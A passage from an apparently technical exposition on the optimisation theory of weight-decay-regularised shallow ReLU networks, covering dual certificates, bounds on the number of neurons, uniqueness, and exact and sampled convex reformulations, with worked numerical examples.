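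| 0 to 1 | 1, 2 | w + (1 + √2)·b | from 1 down to −1 |
| 1 to 2 | 2 | −√2·(2w + b) | from −1 up to 0 |
| right of 2 | none | 0 | 0 |

Neurons that are active to the left of their kink give the same values, because both Σ pⱼ and Σ pⱼ·xⱼ are zero. So |η| = 1 only for kinks at x = 0, where η = 1, and at x = 1, where η = −1. These values match the signs of the two neurons in f, so f is optimal. Its total variation is 1 + 2√2, which equals Σ pⱼ·yⱼ, as expected.

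Any other optimal network must be a combination of max(0, x), max(0, −x), max(0, x − 1) and max(0, 1 − x). Only max(0, 1 − x) is non-zero at x = 0, where the label is 0, so its weight must be zero. The weight of max(0, −x) must then also be zero to match the label at x = −1. The labels at x = 1 and x = 2 determine the other two weights, so the optimal network is unique.

### Why the certificate reaches one at a single point

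In the table, η is a linear function of (w, b) on each cell. This is true for any data, since each neuron's outputs on the data are linear there:

η(u) = z·u, where z is the sum of pⱼ·x̃ⱼ over the active data points.

Suppose η(u) = 1 at some direction u inside the cell, where η(u) = z·u. Since η never exceeds 1, z·u has a local maximum on the sphere at u. A nonzero linear function has only one local maximum on the sphere, so u = z/|z|. Similarly, η can equal −1 inside the cell only at −z/|z|. Opposite directions are never active on the same data points, so at most one of these two lies in the cell. If no data point is active, η is zero and the cell contains neither. Each cell therefore has at most one direction in its interior where an optimal network can have a neuron.

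The same argument works on the boundary between cells, in fewer dimensions. The neurons whose kink passes through a given set of data points form a smaller sphere, and the projection of z onto the subspace containing that sphere replaces z.

The proof also shows that, up to sign, an optimal neuron inside a cell points along z, a weighted sum of the data points on which it is active. The weight pⱼ of each data point is its remaining error divided by nλ. These n weights therefore determine the possible directions of all neurons, even in an infinitely wide network. For example, if the data points are x = 1 and 2 with labels 2 and 3, then p = (1/√2, 0) is a certificate. In the cell where both points are active, z is (1, 1)/√2, which is the direction of the merged neuron max(0, x + 1).

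Part of this holds even where the loss is not at its minimum. Wherever gradient descent can come to rest, the derivative of the loss in each neuron's (w, b) is zero. For a neuron inside a cell this gives

(w, b) = a·z,

with the same z for all neurons in the cell. Non-zero neurons that come to rest inside one cell therefore line up along one direction, whether or not the network is optimal. But at such a point |η| may exceed one in some other cell, and a new neuron there would then lower the loss.

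### Counting the cells

For n data points in d dimensions, Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that the number of cells is at most

2·[C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d)],

where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. The count equals this number when the points are in general position, which in the plane means that no three are on a line. For nine points in the plane it gives 2·(1 + 8 + 28) = 74.

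Counting regions on the sphere of directions, where each data point's boundary is a great circle, also gives 74. One circle divides the sphere into two regions. Each new circle crosses every earlier one twice, and each of its arcs between crossings splits a region in two. The second circle therefore adds 2 regions, the third adds 4, and the ninth adds 16, for a total of 2 + 2 + 4 + … + 16 = 74.

Since optimal neurons can also sit on boundaries, the number of cells is not automatically a bound on the number of neurons. Del Grande and colleagues count the boundary pieces too. For nine points in the plane there are

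- 74 regions,
- 9 × 16 = 144 arcs, since the eight other circles cut each circle into 16 arcs,
- 36 × 2 = 72 crossing points, since each of the 36 pairs of circles crosses twice.

If |η| = 1 at a point inside a region, then |η| < 1 on the region's boundary. Likewise, if |η| = 1 at a point inside an arc, then |η| < 1 at the arc's end points. Del Grande and colleagues therefore use the largest of the three counts, 144, as their bound. Allowing three cases for each of the nine data points would give a cruder bound of 3⁹ = 19,683.

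Liang and colleagues obtain a smaller bound, one less than twice the number of ways a line can separate the points into two groups. This is the number of cells minus one, or 73 here. They prove it for networks that noisy gradient descent selects as the noise vanishes, and the same counting works for the certificate of an optimal network. A closed cell contains at most one direction with η = 1 and one with η = −1, and if it contains both, they are on its boundary. Every boundary direction belongs to at least two closed cells. If we split each boundary neuron evenly among the cells it touches, no cell receives more than one neuron in total, and the cell with no active points receives none. There are therefore at most 73 neurons, so de Dios and Bruna's count of one neuron per cell is correct as a total, even though a single closed cell can contain two.

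The difference between the two bounds matters more in higher dimensions. Liang and colleagues show that if n ≥ 2d + 1 and the points are in general position, their bound is smaller than that of Del Grande and colleagues by a factor of at least 2ᵈ/(d + 1)². For d = 10 this factor is more than eight.

Both bounds can be enormous. For 1,000 points in ten dimensions, Cover's formula gives about 5·10²³ cells. If there are at most d + 1 points in general position, all 2ⁿ patterns are possible. In practice, the number of neurons is much smaller. Del Grande and colleagues trained 100,000 neurons on five points in the plane, without a separate bias, which gives ten cells on the circle of directions. The trained network had only three directions. One was inside a cell and pointed along z, as the formula requires, and the other two were on boundaries. In runs with eleven values of λ between 1 and 5·10⁻⁷,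 the number of directions rose as λ fell but stayed below ten. The researchers removed neurons with small output weights every 200 training steps, so the experiment is better evidence about the optimum than about training without this pruning.

### When there is only one optimal network

Optimal networks share their directions, but they need not be identical. Take two data points at x = −√3 and x = √3, both with label 1. One optimal network is the constant 1, which needs a single neuron with (w, b) = (0, 1). Another is

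f(x) = ¼·max(0, 1 + √3·x) + ¼·max(0, 1 − √3·x).

At each data point, one of its neurons outputs 4 and the other outputs 0, so f is 1 there. Since (√3, 1) has length 2, each neuron adds ½ to the penalty, and the total penalty is 1 for both networks. The certificate p = (½, ½) proves that both are optimal. For a neuron with unit-length weights, the sum of its outputs at the data points, weighted by p, reaches one only in these three directions, each in a different cell.

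Every mixture of the two networks is also optimal, so an optimal network can have one, two or three neurons. The networks agree on the data but differ between the data points. At x = 0, the constant network outputs 1 and the other outputs ½. The same thing happens with weight decay of strength 0 < λ < 1, where all optimal networks make the same slightly smaller predictions on the data.

Del Grande and colleagues give two conditions that together guarantee a unique optimal network:

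- |η| is below one at every direction except those of the network's neurons.
- The neurons' output vectors are linearly independent, where a neuron's output vector is the list of its outputs on the n data points.

If the certificate satisfies the first condition, every optimal network must use the same directions. If the output vectors are linearly independent, only one choice of output weights gives the optimal predictions. In the example with two data points, the output vectors (1, 1), (0, 2) and (2, 0) are dependent, as any three vectors in two dimensions are. The output vectors can be independent only if there are at most n neurons, and the next section explains why some optimal network always has at most n.

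One can check the condition on η at finitely many directions, because each region, arc or crossing point contains at most one candidate. For linear independence, Del Grande and colleagues give a test that uses only the activation patterns. It uses a table with a row for each of the N neurons and a column for each data point, with a 1 where the neuron is active and a 0 elsewhere. The neurons' output vectors are independent if some N columns form a square table whose determinant is non-zero and equal in absolute value to its permanent, which is the same sum of products without the minus signs. All the non-zero products in the determinant then have the same sign, so they cannot cancel when each 1 is replaced by the neuron's actual positive output.

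A simple case is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros on one side of it, which has determinant 1 and permanent 1. In one of the authors' experiments, two neurons had the patterns (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 1, 0). With these patterns as rows, the first two columns form such a table, so the output vectors are independent. The authors caution that their conditions are probably stricter than necessary.

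Certificates can also prove uniqueness when the data are some of a function's Fourier coefficients, which measure how strongly it oscillates at given frequencies, rather than its values at points. *Sampling Theory for Super-Resolution with Implicit Neural Representations* (2025) constructs a certificate for this case, showing that a function made of one ReLU neuron is the unique minimiser.

### Small errors in the labels

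Real labels contain errors, and fitting them exactly can take additional neurons. In the example with four data points, change the label at x = −1 from 0 to 0.01. The minimum-norm interpolator is then

f(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) + 0.01·max(0, −x),

which has a third neuron. The certificate from the table still applies, because η is 1 at the direction of max(0, −x). Any positive error at this label, however small, adds the neuron.

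With weight decay, the network does not have to fit the labels exactly, and Del Grande and colleagues give conditions under which small label errors do not change the number of neurons. Suppose a minimum-norm interpolator of the error-free labels has N neurons and satisfies the two uniqueness conditions with the certificate whose vector p is shortest. If λ is small enough and the size of the label errors is at most a fixed multiple of λ, every optimal network for the noisy labels has exactly N neurons. Their output weights have the same signs as the interpolator's, and their weights and directions converge to the interpolator's as λ goes to zero.

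The label errors have to be small compared with λ because the numbers pⱼ are the remaining errors on the data divided by nλ, so a label error changes the certificate in proportion to the error divided by λ. If this ratio and λ are both small, the new certificate is close to the old one everywhere, so it can reach size one only near the old neurons. Near a neuron inside a cell, η is linear, so it reaches size one at most once. The neuron also cannot disappear, because the optimal measures converge to the original one.

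If a neuron lies on a boundary, the regions on either side could each contribute a neuron nearby, and the original neuron might split in two. To prevent this, Del Grande and colleagues require the directions of z, or of its projection, to all be different for the regions and boundary pieces that meet at the neuron. Then only the boundary piece that contains the neuron can contribute one nearby.

For neurons inside cells they also prove a rate: the errors in the output weights and in the directions are at most proportional to λ. The example with data points at x = 1 and 2 and labels 2 and 3 shows how this works. As λ goes to zero, the optimal network is the single neuron with the vector (1, 1). For small λ > 0 the vector is

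(1 + √2·λ, 1 − 2√2·λ)

to first order. At λ = 0.01 it is about (1.014, 0.972), and the kink moves from −1 to about −0.96. If the labels are also wrong by +0.01 at x = 1 and −0.01 at x = 2, the vector moves by a further (−0.02, 0.03). The network still has one neuron.

This rate also requires the neurons' output vectors and their derivatives with respect to the neurons' directions to be linearly independent. Each neuron contributes d + 1 vectors of length n, so there must be at least N·(d + 1) data points. With nine points in the plane, the theorem covers at most three neurons.

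For exact interpolation this is a strong restriction, because N neurons have only N·(d + 1) free parameters. If there are more data points than that, N neurons inside cells can fit only exceptional label vectors, such as those generated by a small network. Del Grande and colleagues point out that a similar argument works without an exact fit, at a fixed λ as the label errors shrink. They tested it on five points in the plane with λ = 0.2, where the optimal network had two neurons, both inside cells. As the label errors rose from 0.0005 to 0.0024, the changes in the output weights and directions grew in proportion.

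A certificate p also guarantees that changing the labels from y to y′ increases the smallest total variation by at least Σⱼ pⱼ·(y′ⱼ − yⱼ). In the example with four data points, p is about 3.83 at x = 1, so raising that label from 1 to 1.1 raises the smallest total variation by at least 0.38. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces* (2026) uses a related inequality for networks whose neurons come from a fixed finite list. In that inequality, the variation norms of two functions differ by at most the distance between the functions times the size of the certificate. The paper finds the smallest certificate by solving a convex quadratic program.

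### What the argument needs

Both proofs depend on the ReLU being linear on each side of zero. Other functions with this property, such as the absolute value, also work because the data points divide the directions into the same cells. A smooth function such as the hyperbolic tangent has no cells, so adding the vectors of two neurons changes their combined output on the data, and η is curved everywhere. Neither argument then applies. The strict triangle inequality also needs weight decay to include the biases. Otherwise the penalty for (1, 0) and (1, −1) would be 2 both before and after merging, and de Dios and Bruna note that their theorem is then false.

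The data set must also be finite, and the number of neurons can grow with the number of data points. Suppose the labels are x²/2 at 1,000 points between 0 and 1. No three of these points lie on a line, so each linear piece of a network that fits them passes through at most two. The network therefore has at least 500 pieces and 499 kinks, which require at least 499 neurons. If every x between 0 and 1 has a label, there are data points between any two kinks in that interval, so almost every neuron has its own cell and there is nothing to merge.

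## How few neurons are enough, and can a convex program find them?

For n data points, at least one optimal network has no more than n neurons, however wide the networks are allowed to be. The bound of one neuron per cell applies to all optimal networks, but it is much larger. For 1,000 points in ten dimensions, it is about 5·10²³ neurons, compared with 1,000. A convex program can find an optimal network exactly, but it has variables for every cell, so in high dimensions people solve an approximate version.

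### Removing neurons until n are left

If an optimal network has more than n neurons, their output vectors are linearly dependent because they lie in n-dimensional space. We can therefore change the output weights in fixed proportions without changing any prediction. As long as no weight changes sign, the total variation changes at a constant rate. That rate must be zero, because otherwise a small step in one direction would lower the total variation, and the network would not be optimal. So we can keep going until some weight reaches zero, remove that neuron, and repeat until the remaining output vectors are linearly independent. At most n neurons then remain.

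In the previous section's example, two data points at x = ±√3 both have label 1. One optimal network has three neurons of unit length with output vectors (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) and output weights ½, ¼ and ¼. Twice the first vector equals the sum of the other two, so raising the first weight by 2t and lowering the others by t changes neither the predictions nor the total variation. At t = ¼ only the first neuron, the constant one, is left, and at t = −¼ only the other two are left. The bound on the number of neurons in any optimal network is the number of cells minus one, which is 3 here, so the three-neuron network reaches it. This is possible only because the optimum is not unique. Whenever an optimal network has more than n neurons, the same kind of weight change produces a family of optimal networks.

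De Dios and Bruna state the result as a representer theorem, in which the extreme points of the set of minimum-norm interpolators have at most n atoms. An extreme point is a solution that is not an average of two other solutions. In the example, the networks with one and two neurons are extreme points, but the network with three is not. *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (its 2023 title) uses the neuron removal to prune networks. The number of neurons left is at most the dimension of the span of the output vectors, and the method beat naive pruning rules in experiments.

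Many papers give the bound as n + 1 because they use Carathéodory's theorem. The output vectors of all unit-length neurons, together with their negatives, are points in n-dimensional space. The smallest total variation that fits the labels is the factor by which the convex hull of these points must be scaled to put the label vector on its boundary. Carathéodory's theorem expresses any point in the hull as a weighted average of at most n + 1 of the original points, but a point on the boundary needs only n.

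Some datasets need close to this many neurons. In the previous section, fitting the labels x²/2 at 1,000 points took at least 499. But a network can come close to the optimum with fewer. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (Baturin, 2026) shows that the best penalised loss at width l exceeds its infinite-width value by at most a constant times 1/√l, where the constant does not depend on the number of data points. The proof draws l neurons at random from a nearly optimal network, with probability proportional to their output weight, and gives each an equal share of the total output weight. The penalty stays the same, and the error in the outputs shrinks as 1/√l. The theorem needs a loss with bounded slope, such as the logistic loss, so it does not cover squared error.

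### The smallest sum and the fewest neurons

Since all optimal networks share a list of directions, only the output weights on that list remain to be chosen. De Dios and Bruna write this as a linear program. If u₁, …, u_S are the directions and z₁, …, z_S the output weights, the task is to minimise

|z₁| + … + |z_S| subject to Σₛ zₛ·max(0, uₛ·x̃ⱼ) = yⱼ for every data point.

Splitting each weight into a positive and a negative part makes the objective linear, but finding the directions requires solving the original problem.

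The smallest sum does not always go with the fewest neurons. Move the two data points in the example to x = ±2 and keep both labels at 1. A single neuron, the constant 1, still fits them with a total variation of 1. But the network

f(x) = ⅕·max(0, 1 + 2x) + ⅕·max(0, 1 − 2x)

fits them too, and its total variation is only 2/√5, or about 0.89. Weight decay therefore prefers two neurons where one would do. With the points at x = ±1.5, the same kind of pair would cost 1.11, and the constant neuron wins. The switch happens at ±√3, where the two solutions tie.

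De Dios and Bruna describe the linear program's solution as generically the sparsest. That can hold only among networks built from the listed directions. At x = ±2, the list leaves out the constant neuron because no optimal network contains it.

For any larger list of directions, a standard condition from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, guarantees that a network fitting the data with k neurons has a smaller sum of absolute output weights than any other fit. The condition is that every nonzero change of the output weights that leaves all predictions the same has a smaller total size on any k neurons than on all the others together. Such a change adds more to the rest of the sum than it can remove from the k neurons. At x = ±2, replacing the constant neuron by the pair removes a weight of 1 and adds only 0.89, so the condition fails for k =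 1. *Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks Learn the Simplest Models* (2022) studies a condition of this kind, called neural isometry, under which training recovers the simplest network exactly.

Without any penalty, far fewer than n neurons can fit the data. *Global Minimizers of $\ell^p$-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) uses an earlier result that 4⌈n/d⌉ neurons can interpolate n points, which is 40 neurons for 1,000 points in 100 dimensions. The points must be in general position, since the 1,000 points on a line need 499 neurons whatever the dimension of the space. These 40 neurons aren't guaranteed to have a small total variation, so weight decay may well lead to a different network.

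### The exact convex program

We can let an optimiser choose the directions in each cell instead of fixing them in advance. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, showed that this gives a convex program with finitely many variables.

Number the cells from 1 to P, and let dᵢⱼ be 1 if the neurons of cell i are active on data point j and 0 if they are not. Each cell gets two weight vectors of length d + 1, vᵢ⁺ for a neuron with positive output weight and vᵢ⁻ for one with negative output weight. The program minimises

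(1/2n) Σⱼ ( Σᵢ dᵢⱼ·x̃ⱼ·(vᵢ⁺ − vᵢ⁻) − yⱼ )² + λ Σᵢ ( |vᵢ⁺| + |vᵢ⁻| )

subject to these constraints for every cell i and every data point j:

- x̃ⱼ·vᵢ⁺ ≥ 0 and x̃ⱼ·vᵢ⁻ ≥ 0 if dᵢⱼ = 1,
- x̃ⱼ·vᵢ⁺ ≤ 0 and x̃ⱼ·vᵢ⁻ ≤ 0 if dᵢⱼ = 0.

The numbers dᵢⱼ are constants that depend only on the inputs, so the predictions are linear in the unknowns. The constraints keep each vector in its own cone, where a ReLU neuron with that vector outputs dᵢⱼ·x̃ⱼ·v. The penalty is the sum of the vectors' lengths, not their squares. This penalty, called the group lasso, sets whole vectors to zero, which switches off the corresponding cell's neuron.

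Each non-zero vector v in the solution is one neuron. For a network without the factor 1/m in front, its weights are

(w, b) = v/√|v| and a = ±√|v|,

with a plus sign for v⁺ and a minus sign for v⁻. With the factor 1/m, we multiply both by √m. The neuron is balanced, and its weight decay is exactly λ|v|.

Pilanci and Ergen use duality to prove that the two problems have the same minimum, splitting the condition that the dual certificate stays below one into a separate condition for each cell. *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci, 2020) gives a more direct proof. Adding up the vectors of the neurons in each cell turns any network into a feasible point of the program, and by the merging argument this does not raise the loss. Conversely, any feasible point yields a network with the same predictions and penalty. One pair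 per cell is enough only because merging never raises weight decay. With a penalty on how steeply the function may change, the program in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) has to allow a pattern to appear more than once.

### A case with three data points

Wang and colleagues work through an example with inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), labels 1, 0 and 0, and no bias. Three lines through the origin divide the plane of input weights (w₁, w₂) into six cells, so the program has twelve vectors. With λ = 1/30, multiplying the objective by n = 3 gives half the sum of squared errors plus 0.1 times the total length of the vectors, and doesn't change which vectors minimize it.

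Only one of the twelve vectors is non-zero at the optimum. It is the positive vector of the cell where the neuron is active on (1, 0) and (1, 1). It equals (0.86, −0.79) and has length 1.17, so the network's single neuron has input weights (0.79, −0.73) and output weight 1.08. The predictions are 0.86, 0 and 0.07, and the objective is 0.129.

The certificate confirms this. The table gives its largest size in each cell.

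| Active data points | Cell | Largest \|η\| |
|---|---|---|
| all three | w₁ > 0, w₂ > 0 | 0.74 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | w₁ > 0, w₂ < 0, w₁ + w₂ > 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | w₁ > 0, w₁ + w₂ < 0 | 0.999 |
| none | w₁ < 0, w₂ < 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | w₂ > 0, w₁ + w₂ < 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | w₁ < 0, w₂ > 0, w₁ + w₂ > 0 | 0.68 |

The size reaches one only at the direction of the neuron, so the optimal network is unique up to splitting that neuron into copies. Wang and colleagues also trained a width-five network on these data with gradient descent, and its neurons ended up along the same direction, within numerical tolerance.

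The value 0.999 occurs on the boundary with the winning cell, only about 2° from the optimal direction. A neuron there would output zero at (1, 1), and the best such network has an objective of 0.131 instead of 0.129. This matters below because approximate methods often miss the right cell but find a neighbouring one.

### From what width training has the same optimum

Let m* be the smallest number of non-zero vectors in any solution of the convex program. Ordinary networks of width m* or more can reach the program's minimum, so the best loss stops improving at m*. By the removal argument, m* is at most n, and in the three-point example it is 1. Wang and colleagues also show that, for any width m ≥ m*, the program yields every optimal network, up to reordering neurons and splitting them into copies.

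Training may not find the optimum even when it is available. Wang and colleagues prove that any point where gradient descent can come to rest is a global optimum of a smaller convex program that includes only the activation patterns (the three-valued ones from the previous section) of the network's own neurons. So a network stuck at a bad resting point lacks a pattern that it needs. In the three-point example, suppose all neurons start in the cell where they are active only on (0, 1), which has label 0. They have nothing useful to fit there, so if they stay in the cell, weight decay shrinks them to zero and the objective ends at 0.5.

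Stochastic gradient descent is less likely to get stuck when the network is wider. Pilanci and Ergen trained networks on five points, x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with labels 1, −1, 1, 1 and −1, ten times at each of the widths 8, 15 and 50. The share of runs that reached the optimum rose with the width. The convex program for these data has only ten patterns and 40 variables, and solving it took 1.2 seconds, compared with 420 seconds for gradient descent.

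Wang and colleagues prove that once m is at least n + 1 + m*, any network can be connected to an optimal one by a path along which the loss never rises. The path first removes neurons, at constant loss, until at most n + 1 are non-zero, which leaves at least m* zero neurons, enough to hold an optimal network. It then shrinks the old neurons while growing the optimal ones, and the loss cannot rise because it is convex in the measure. Gradient descent need not follow this path, because a neuron whose weights are all zero has zero gradient and stays at zero.

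For a full data distribution rather than n points, Baturin bounds the height of the barrier that a path between two near-optimal networks has to cross. The bound falls like m^(−1/(d+1)), where m is the width and d is the input dimension, so halving it in ten dimensions takes about 2,000 times the width.

The optimal networks of a given width form a set in the space of weights, and Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024), in *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality*, show that the shape of this set changes abruptly at certain widths. Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and $\ell_2$-regularization on the loss landscape*, solve the simplest case completely, with inputs on a line and no bias. The only directions are then right and left. In the notation used here, the slope to the right of zero is

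S(Σ xⱼyⱼ) / Σ xⱼ²,

where the sums run over the data points with xⱼ > 0 and S moves its argument towards zero by nλ, stopping at zero. The left side has the same formula with |xⱼ| in place of xⱼ.

For example, take x = −1 with label ½ and x = 1 with label 2. With λ = 0.1, the right neuron has slope 1.8 and the left one 0.3, so m* = 2. With λ = 0.3, the right neuron has slope 1.4 and the left neuron is off because ½ is less than nλ = 0.6, so m* = 1. Optimal networks of width m* differ only in the order of their neurons. A wider network can also split its two neurons into copies. Eshima and Yamada calculate that the set of optimal weights then has m − 2 dimensions, against 2m − 2 without weight decay. Extra width therefore adds more ways to write the same one or two neurons.

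They also find that weight decay has to shrink as the network gets wider. In the loss used here, the penalty per neuron, λ/m, shrinks at the same rate as the factor 1/m in front of the network, so the threshold nλ does not depend on m. If the penalty shrinks more slowly than that factor, the threshold grows with m, and in a sufficiently wide network all weights are zero at the optimum. In their experiments with such settings, the weights collapsed to zero under stochastic gradient descent but not under Adam or AdamW.

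### What the exact program costs

A 1986 algorithm by Edelsbrunner and colleagues lists all cells in about nʳ steps, where r is the rank of the data, which is at most d + 1 with a bias. The convex program has 2(d + 1)P variables and 2nP constraints. Pilanci and Ergen bound the number of operations needed to solve it by a constant times d³r³(n/r)³ʳ. With a bias, this bound grows like n⁶ for one-dimensional inputs and n³³ for ten-dimensional inputs.

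The earlier exact method, which searches over all activation patterns of all m neurons, takes about 2ᵐ·nᵈᵐ steps, so its exponent grows with both the width m and the dimension d. Pilanci and Ergen removed the width from the exponent but not the dimension. They argue that removing the dimension is impossible unless P = NP, because Boob, Dey and Lan proved that exact training is NP-hard even for two neurons. According to Kim and Pilanci (2024), *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*, Goel and colleagues (2020) showed that even for a single neuron, it is NP-hard to approximate the best error within a factor that grows with nd.

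These hardness results apply to worst-case data and very narrow networks without weight decay. Kim and Pilanci point out that extra width makes the problem easier, although it adds variables. But de Dios and Bruna conclude from lower bounds for a broad class of learning algorithms that some kinds of data require exponential computation even for infinitely wide networks.

The exact program is practical when the number of patterns is small. Pilanci and Ergen mention convolutional networks, where each filter covers a patch of, for example, nine pixels, so r is 9 whatever the size of the image. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) assumes neurons with few non-zero input weights. With 1,000 points in ten dimensions, if each neuron uses only one input and a bias, each input contributes at most 2n = 2,000 patterns, for a total of at most 20,000 instead of 5·10²³.

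### Dropping constraints and sampling patterns

There are two ways to make the program smaller, and people often combine them. One is to drop the cone constraints. The vectors vᵢ⁺ and vᵢ⁻ then merge into a single unconstrained vector, and the program becomes a plain group lasso. Its solution describes a gated ReLU network, in which a fixed pattern determines which inputs activate a neuron and the weights determine only its output on those inputs.

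In the three-point example, the relaxed program uses the pattern active only on (1, 0) and picks the vector (0.9, 0). The objective is 0.095, below the true minimum of 0.129, because no ReLU neuron behaves this way. A ReLU neuron with weights (0.9, 0) is also active on (1, 1), where it outputs 0.9 instead of 0.

To get back to a ReLU network, we write (0.9, 0) as a difference of two vectors in the cone, (0.9, −0.9) and (0, −0.9). This keeps the predictions but raises the total length from 0.9 to 2.17 and the objective to 0.222. The second neuron happens to output zero on all three points, so deleting it lowers the objective to 0.132, within 3% of the optimum.

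The other way, suggested by Pilanci and Ergen, is to draw random weight vectors, record their activation patterns, and solve the program with only those patterns. The result is exact if and only if some optimal network has all its neurons in the sampled cells. In the three-point example, the right cell covers an eighth of the circle, so twenty random draws all miss it with probability 7%. With 10²³ cells, a random draw almost never lands in a particular one, so sampling can work only if nearby patterns are almost as good.

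Kim and Pilanci prove a guarantee of this kind for random data. They assume that the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers and that n/d = c is a constant of at least 1. Let

m = κ·max( m*, 320·(√c + 1)²·log(n/δ) ) with κ ≥ 1,

and sample m/2 patterns, where δ sets the allowed probability of failure. Then, with high probability, the sampled program's minimum is at most C·√(log 2n) times the true minimum, for some constant C. The proof first shows that the program without cone constraints loses little when it uses only the sampled patterns. It then shows that splitting its vectors into differences, as in the example, lengthens them by a factor of order √(log 2n) at most. An interior-point solver needs on the order of d³m³ steps, so the whole method runs in polynomial time.

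With n = 300, d = 10 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 69,000 patterns, but about 30 were enough in Kim and Pilanci's experiment of that size. The theorem bounds only the value of the loss. Even networks much closer to the optimum can use many directions, so being within a factor of √(log 2n) does not determine the effective width. The removal argument works for any list of patterns, so the sampled program always has a solution with at most n neurons.

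Kim and Pilanci extend the guarantee to gradient descent from random weights, assuming that fewer than half of the initial activation patterns change during training. They checked this on random data and on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. But the assumption suits networks whose neurons change direction only a little, so it is least plausible when feature learning is strong.

Patterns from a trained network are often better than random ones. Pilanci and Ergen compared stochastic gradient descent with several sampled programs on 106 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. Gradient descent reached an objective of 0.0042 and a test accuracy of 62.8%. The program that used the trained network's patterns plus some random ones reached 0.0022 and 66.8%. With the untrained network's patterns, the objective was 0.0032, but the accuracy was 60.2%, lower than gradient descent's. *Convex Optimization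 for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) applies the sampled program at larger scale and relies on a result that it keeps the same optimum under mild conditions. For data with many cells, a random sample is unlikely to contain an optimal network's patterns, so an approximate guarantee is safer.

### Several outputs

If the network has k outputs instead of one, each neuron has a vector of k outgoing weights, and its contribution to the predictions on the n data points is a table with n rows and k columns. The removal argument still works, but each table has nk entries, so it can leave as many as nk neurons. We can lower this bound when k is larger than n. At an optimum, each neuron's outgoing vector is a weighted sum of the remaining errors on the n data points, so all these vectors lie in a space of at most n dimensions. The tables then lie in a space of at most n² dimensions,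 so n² neurons are enough for any number of outputs.

Jacot, Hongler and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Learning in $L_{2}$-regularized DNNs*, had proved a bound of n(n + 1) that also covers every hidden layer of a deep network. Their proof uses the fact that the penalised loss depends on a hidden layer only through two symmetric n × n tables, which contain the inner products between data points before and after the ReLU. Each neuron adds one pair of tables. Because such a pair has n(n + 1) free entries, Carathéodory's theorem for cones gives the bound.

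The number of neurons needed can grow quadratically with the number of data points n. Jacot and colleagues show this with a data set that needs n²/4 neurons. For n = 6, point j has a 1 in coordinate j and zeros elsewhere, and the network has six outputs and no bias. The points are divided into two groups of three. The target for output l at point j is 3 if j = l, 1 if j and l are in different groups, and 0 if they are different points in the same group.

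Let hᵢ be the list of neuron i's six outputs and aᵢ its outgoing weights. The six network outputs with j = l add up to 18. Their sum equals Σᵢ hᵢ·aᵢ, which is at most ½ Σᵢ (|hᵢ|² + |aᵢ|²). For these inputs, |hᵢ| is at most the length of the neuron's input weights. Half the sum of squared weights is therefore at least 18, and it equals 18 only if aᵢ = hᵢ for every neuron. Nine neurons achieve this, one for each pair of points from different groups, with weights of 1 on both points.

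The network needs at least nine neurons. Since aᵢ = hᵢ and ReLU outputs are never negative, an output of 0 for two points in the same group means that no neuron is active on both. Each neuron is therefore active on at most one point per group, so it contributes to at most one of the nine pairs. For 100 data points, the same construction needs 2,500 neurons.

On ordinary data, far fewer neurons were needed. Jacot and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on 1,000 MNIST images, and on 1,000 random inputs labelled by a network with hidden layers of ten neurons. In both cases the training loss stopped improving at a width of about 10, while the bound is about a million. They could not be sure that training had reached the global minimum, and some runs on the random inputs stayed above the plateau, so they kept the best of three runs at each width.

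*Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) replaces the n(n + 1) bound with smaller ones that depend on the data. It keeps the neurons that training has found and chooses their outgoing weights by solving a convex problem, the multi-task lasso, whose penalty removes a neuron from all outputs at once. This can also compress a trained network. Kim and colleagues have since extended their description of the optimal networks and how they connect to each other to cover shallow networks with several outputs.

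## Does the result depend on what is penalised?

The last two sections assumed that weight decay acts on every weight, including the biases. People often leave the biases out, as Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026) note in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*. If they do, some optimal network still has few neurons, but others can have infinitely many. Even with the biases included, the guarantee of finitely many neurons needs a finite data set. Other penalties give sparse networks even when the data set is infinite, but they make the problem nonconvex.

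### What a kink costs

Suppose the inputs are real numbers and the network has a skip connection, meaning it can add any straight line a₀·x + b₀ to its output without penalty. A neuron a·max(0, w·x + b) has its kink at t = −b/w and changes the slope there by c = a·|w|.

If the penalty covers only a and w, the smallest cost is |a|·|w| = |c|, by the rescaling argument from the first section. If the penalty also covers b, the smallest cost is |a|·√(w² + b²), which equals |c|·√(1 + t²) because b = −w·t.

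A neuron that is active to the left of its kink differs from one that is active to the right only by a straight line, which the free term absorbs. The cheapest network for a given function therefore needs one neuron per kink, and its total cost is

- Σ |cₖ| without a penalty on biases,
- Σ |cₖ|·√(1 + tₖ²) with one.

For infinitely wide networks, the sums become the integrals ∫|f″(x)| dx and ∫√(1 + x²)·|f″(x)| dx, where a kink counts as a concentrated amount of f″. The first is the total change of slope, which does not depend on where the kinks are. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) derived it in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*. Boursier and Flammarion derived the second, which penalises a kink more the further it is from zero.

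Without an unpenalised linear term, the penalty may also depend on the linear part of the function. When the constant and biases are unpenalised, Savarese and colleagues find that the penalty for a function f is the larger of ∫|f″(x)| dx and |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)|, the absolute value of the sum of the slopes at the two far ends. For f(x) = x this gives 2, the same as its variation norm in the first section.

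### Four points and three ways to fit them

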